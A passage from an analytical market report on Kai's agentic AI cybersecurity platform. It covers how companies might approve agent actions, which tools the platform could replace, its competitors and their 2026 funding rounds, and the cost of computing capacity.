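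Most companies that buy a product like Kai's will therefore probably start by approving its actions, and they can use that period to measure its errors. If staff carefully check 300 proposed actions and find no mistakes, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate for similar actions is below 1%. After 3,000 without a mistake, it can be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. It could then stop requiring approval for that kind of action but still require it for riskier ones. But this record covers only ordinary work, and an attacker will try to create a case unlike any of the 3,000. The limits on the agents' permissions should therefore stay even when approval is no longer required.

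## Competitors, and whether one platform can replace many tools

Kai's sales pitch is that one platform can defend a company better than dozens of separate products. Antova told Cybercrime Magazine that Fortune 500 companies have 80 to 120 security tools on average, though the article gives no source for that number. She added that attackers don't consider product categories when choosing how to break in.

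In the attack on the accountant's account, for example, the evidence was spread across the login system, the file servers and a network monitor. If these are separate products, nobody sees the whole attack until an analyst combines their records. Bolzoni told Anthropic that adding AI to each product doesn't solve this, because fragmented systems with AI produce fragmented results faster.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts, and on a normal day 50 of them register a new phone and 50 log in from an unfamiliar country. An AI assistant in each product would have 50 events a day to explain, nearly all of them innocent. If the two events were independent, both would happen to the same account only about once every four days, so anyone who can see both records would have far fewer cases to investigate. The real overlap would be a bit larger, because travelers sometimes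 lose their phones and register new ones.

But this is an argument for combining the data. A company can do that without replacing the products that collect it.

### Which tools Kai could replace

In its launch release, Kai claimed that its platform replaces fragmented tools and is not an upgrade to a company's existing ones. But its agents get their data from the customer's scanners, logs and inventories, and SiliconANGLE reported that they act through the customer's existing security systems, so Kai would be useless if the customer removed all of these. The directory CyberSecTools describes Kai as both a replacement for fragmented tools and a "reasoning layer" above them.

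The table gives a rough division, based on how Kai works and the capabilities that Kovacs listed.

| Type of tool | What it does | Could Kai replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability ranking | Combines scanner findings and sorts them by risk | Yes |
| Response playbooks | Run fixed steps after an alert | Yes |
| Threat intelligence management | Links reports to the company's machines | Yes, but someone still has to write the reports |
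| Log storage and alerting | Keeps logs and applies detection rules to them | Partly |
| Vulnerability scanners | Find software with known flaws | Only a few, such as those for internet-facing systems |
| Endpoint protection | Records activity on laptops and servers, and can isolate them | No |
| Login systems and firewalls | Control who and what can connect | No |
| Patch deployment | Installs updates | No |

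Kai could replace many of the tools that analyze data, but it still needs most of those that collect data or make changes to machines. If a company has 100 tools and 25 are of the types Kai could replace, buying Kai and canceling all 25 would leave it with 76, including Kai. That could save a lot of money, but the company would pay for both Kai and the old tools until the old contracts ran out.

Kai has not said how many products its customers have dropped. Its claim of "replacing fragmentation" is more convincing if it means replacing the manual work between tools, such as comparing two scanners' findings or looking up a machine's owner.

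Kai's dependence on other companies' tools is also a commercial risk. Some of those companies sell competing agents, and they could charge more for access to the data or limit what outside software may do.

### Specialized products and suites

A company may have good reasons to own several tools that seem to do the same job. Brinqa's *AI in Security* argues that companies run several scanners because no single one finds every flaw. Brinqa benefits from this argument, since it sells software that merges the duplicate findings, but the argument is sound. If two scanners each find 80% of the flaws and their misses are independent, together they find 96%. Keeping only one would reduce duplicates but leave more flaws undetected.

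If one platform ranks the flaws, writes the detection rules and contains the attacks, a single bad update could also disrupt all three jobs, whereas separate products fail separately. A specialist can concentrate on one difficult problem, such as monitoring industrial controllers, while Kai has to be good at about a dozen.

The alternative to both approaches is a suite from an established supplier. Palo Alto Networks' *What's New in Cortex* (2026) describes agents that work across the company's suite and run on the customer's choice of Claude or Gemini models. Palo Alto thus offers models from Kai's supplier and also makes the software that runs on customers' laptops. When an account behaves suspiciously, the suite can require another login check or restrict the account's access. A new feature gives analysts step-by-step instructions for repairing vulnerabilities, which is less automation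 than Kai promises.

The July update also connected Palo Alto's browser to the rest of the suite. Until then, according to the company, analysts had to switch between consoles to follow an attack from a web page to a program on a laptop, even when both products came from Palo Alto. This supports Bolzoni's view that older products are hard to join up.

Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, is closer to Kai's main business. Doerr (2026), in *Implement agentic AI in cybersecurity with Tenable Hexa AI*, announced agents that match flaws to the owners of machines, create tickets and start patches. The agents draw on 20 years of Tenable's vulnerability research, and customers can connect their own language models. Doerr reports a modest benefit, with early users saving days per month on basic tasks such as labeling assets. Kai claims far larger savings of 3 million hours a year for one customer,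 but that figure is doubtful.

Established suppliers already have the customers and much of the data, so they can add agents without persuading anyone to install a new platform. Kai's advantage is that it designed its whole platform around language models and has no scanner of its own to favor. Buyers who use several suppliers' products may value that neutrality, but Tenable offers some of it too, because it imports findings from other companies' tools.

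One analyst's account of the fraud-prevention market gives some support to Kai's approach. Jonathan Care of KuppingerCole Analysts recalled in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, that fraud vendors first sold separate products, such as rules engines and tools that recognized devices. A proper market formed when buyers realized they had to combine the signals and decide during the transaction. He expects something similar in products that secure AI agents, and thinks many of the narrower ones will become features of larger platforms. If security operations develop the same way, the product that combines the signals will be worth the most, but an established supplier could own it as easily as Kai.

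### The claim to be first

In its launch release, Kai called its product the first agentic AI cybersecurity platform designed to reason, act and adapt autonomously "at machine speed". Several companies had already launched products that fit most of that description.

Cogent was one of them. Motamedi's *Introducing Cogent* (2025) announced on July 14, 2025 that the company's agents would think, analyze and act independently on vulnerabilities. Ten days later, Sevii launched agents that detect, hunt and remove threats on laptops, in cloud services and in login systems. TechIntelPro's *Sevii Launches First AI-Powered Autonomous Defense Platform* (2025) describes that product as an industry first too. Sevii's agents can act without a person when customers allow it, and they work with existing tools such as CrowdStrike's. Havdala's *Introducing Agentic Exposure Management* (2025) presented Zafran's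 version in December 2025.

Taken literally, Kai's claim to be first is wrong, because Sevii launched more than seven months earlier. Kai may still have been the first to put threat intelligence, exposure management, detection and response on one platform of agents, since Cogent and Zafran concentrated on vulnerabilities and Sevii on attacks in progress. But Kai doesn't define "first" that way in its release, or compare itself with anyone. Who launched first matters little to a customer, especially when the products are only months apart.

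One of the earlier products is also called Kai. Kodem (2025), a separate application security company, introduced an agent with that name at the RSAC security conference in 2025 and expanded it into a team of agents that July. Kodem reports that one financial technology company went from 1,240 open critical findings to fewer than 100 in 30 days, and that the median time to fix reachable flaws fell from 45 days to 4. These results could easily be mistaken for those of the Kai covered in this report, because both companies sort and fix vulnerabilities in applications.

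### Start-ups

Corma, Artemis and Cogent all sell AI agents for security work, but they build different things.

Corma trains its own models for defense, while Kai builds on Anthropic's. In *Corma raises $60M from Sequoia, Khosla Ventures* (Forlini, 2026), Corma's chief executive, Alon Pluda, argued that general models are good at attacking because attackers need the same skills as programmers, whereas defenders mostly have to search logs and stay consistent over thousands of actions. *Corma raises $125M to train cybersecurity-optimized foundation models* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a test in which Corma asked several language models to hack a simulated company network. The models installed a malicious file in 85% of the runs, but later found only 12% of the files they had installed.

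If that gap is real, it's a problem for Kai, which relies on general models. But Corma sells the proposed solution, and the result may depend heavily on which logs and tools the models had. Amazon's agent, for example, caught nearly all the attacks in SIR-Bench, where it started from an alert. Corma also reports that, in its own comparison, one of its models beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the DefenseBench V5 benchmark.

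Corma has to keep paying for training to stay ahead of the large laboratories. Kai gets the laboratories' improvements without paying for training, but so do its competitors.

Artemis concentrates on attacks in progress. Its software watches logins, cloud services and applications, learns what is normal for each company, and can lock a hacked account by itself (Goldman, 2026, *Artemis raises $70M to help fight AI-powered attacks with AI*). Artemis wants to replace systems such as Splunk, which store a company's logs and raise alerts, whereas Kai can replace them only partly.

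Cogent is the competitor closest to Kai's best-documented work, vulnerability management. SiliconANGLE's *Cogent Security raises $42M to scale AI agents for enterprise vulnerability remediation* (2026) explains that Cogent's agents handle the work between finding a flaw and fixing it, using the customer's security and engineering systems. Cogent offers less than Kai outside vulnerability management, but it has published much more about how customers can limit what its agents do.

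### AI laboratories

The companies that make AI models have started selling security products too. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a cycle of "inventory, discover, validate, assign, remediate, and prove", nearly the same cycle that Kai automates. The main stated difference is that OpenAI wants to keep access and action under human control.

OpenAI has expanded Daybreak quickly. On November 5, its announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes. A week later, the company added one tool that automates intrusion tests and another that speeds up the preparation of fixes (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d'IA pour traquer les failles*, 2026). Microsoft, an established security supplier that also develops models, launched its own agentic security system and first cybersecurity model in July (Poireault,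 *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for organizations that protect essential services. That is eight times what Kai has raised, and some energy companies that might buy Kai's platform could presumably qualify.

Anthropic is an awkward competitor because it also supplies Kai's models. Its Claude Security product scans a company's source code and writes patches. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces Claude Security public beta to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the product began as a research preview in February and became a public beta on April 30. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* adds that every Enterprise customer can use it without building an agent. These customers can therefore get something similar to Kai's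 application fixes with very little effort.

Anthropic also has an advantage on price. Suppose a job uses $100,000 of Claude at list prices and costs Anthropic $50,000 to run. Anthropic could sell the finished work for $80,000 and make a profit, while Kai would lose at least $20,000 at that price unless it had a discount or used fewer tokens. But Anthropic has a reason not to undercut Kai too much, since it earns money whenever Kai's customers use the platform.

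Claude Security starts from source code, while most of Kai's work starts from other tools' findings and requires knowing the customer's machines and who owns them. Kai could benefit if Claude Security finds more flaws, because someone has to sort them. Tenable already tells customers how to import Claude Security's findings into its platform, and Kai could do the same.

### The 2026 funding rounds

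Investors have put large sums into many of these companies. The two marked with an asterisk in the table don't compete directly with Kai. Horizon3.ai tests its customers' defenses by attacking them, and Zenity monitors the AI agents that companies use for all kinds of work.

| Date | Company | Amount | Stage | Valuation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 18 | Cogent | $42 million | Series A | Unknown | Agents that manage and fix vulnerabilities |
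| March 10 | Kai | $125 million | Seed and Series A | Unknown | Agents for vulnerabilities and attacks |
| April 15 | Artemis | $70 million | Series A | Undisclosed | Agents that detect and stop attacks |
| August 3 | Horizon3.ai* | $250 million | Series E | Over $2 billion | Automated attacks that test defenses |
| August 3 | Zenity* | $125 million | Series C | Undisclosed | Security for customers' AI agents |
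| August 10 | Corma | $60 million | Seed | Undisclosed | AI models trained for defense |
| November 16 | Corma | $125 million | Series A | $1 billion | AI models trained for defense |

Cogent's figures come from Lazarus (2026), *Bain and Greylock bet $42 million*; Zenity's come from Gordon (2026), *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round*; and Corma's Series A figures come from Dina (2026), *Corma raises $125m at a $1bn valuation, three months out of stealth*. Horizon3.ai is in a different business from Kai but may soon compete with it more directly. SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai raises $250M at $2B-plus valuation for autonomous pentesting* (2026) reports that part of the new funding will pay for agents that fix the weaknesses the company's tests find.

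Kai's funding is large for a young security company but no longer unusual among its rivals. Care told Zorz that security companies raised $1.16 billion in 62 seed and Series A rounds in the third quarter, an average of about $19 million. Kai's two rounds raised more than three times as much as two average rounds would. Corma, which left stealth five months after Kai, has now raised $185 million.

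These sums show that investors think at least one such company could become enormous. Lior Div, whose start-up 7AI sells agents for security operations centers, sees a rare chance to build a company the size of Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike (Alspach, 2026, *7AI CEO Lior Div On Building Up A 'Generational Company'*).

An investor can believe that and still expect most of these companies to fail. Suppose Corma had a 10% chance of becoming worth $20 billion and a 90% chance of becoming worthless. Its expected value would be $2 billion, ignoring the years of waiting and the effect of later funding rounds. Buying shares at a $1 billion valuation would then be a good bet, even though the investor would probably lose the whole investment.

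A large funding round is not evidence that a product works. Investors may have seen private test results, but they also invest because of the founders' reputations, the size of the market and the fear of missing a winner. Those reasons don't show customers how many real dangers Kai's agents miss. Horizon3.ai's round followed 120% growth in annual recurring revenue and a rise to more than 6,500 customers. Those figures are better evidence of demand, but they don't measure how well its tests find weaknesses.

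### Paying for computing capacity

These companies also need a lot of money because AI agents are expensive to run. An extra customer costs a seller of ordinary software very little, but every investigation by an agent uses computing power, so costs rise with the amount of work.

Corma says it has increased its server capacity 24-fold since August to keep up with demand, Dina reports. Pluda wrote in a blog post that organizations are on a waitlist. Pluda called securing capacity "one of our hardest problems", and Corma will spend part of its new $125 million on more. The company did not disclose its starting capacity or its revenue, so the growth could be from 10 servers to 240 or from 1,000 to 24,000. The waitlist could mean that demand is very high or that Corma started with few servers.

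Kai rents its models through Amazon, so it can pay for what it uses without buying servers for customers it doesn't have yet. But its profit depends on using the models sparingly. Suppose a customer paid Kai $1 million a year to process 250 million findings a month. By the earlier estimate for Sonnet 5.5, the model would cost $168,000 a year if Kai sorted the findings into groups of 100, and $16.8 million if it didn't.

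Demand also comes in bursts. When a flaw like PHP2Shell appears, every customer wants an investigation on the same day. A company with its own servers must either keep enough for such days, leaving many idle the rest of the time, or make customers wait when they most need help. Kai avoids the idle servers, but during the emergency it has to compete for the same models with Amazon's other customers, including rival security companies.
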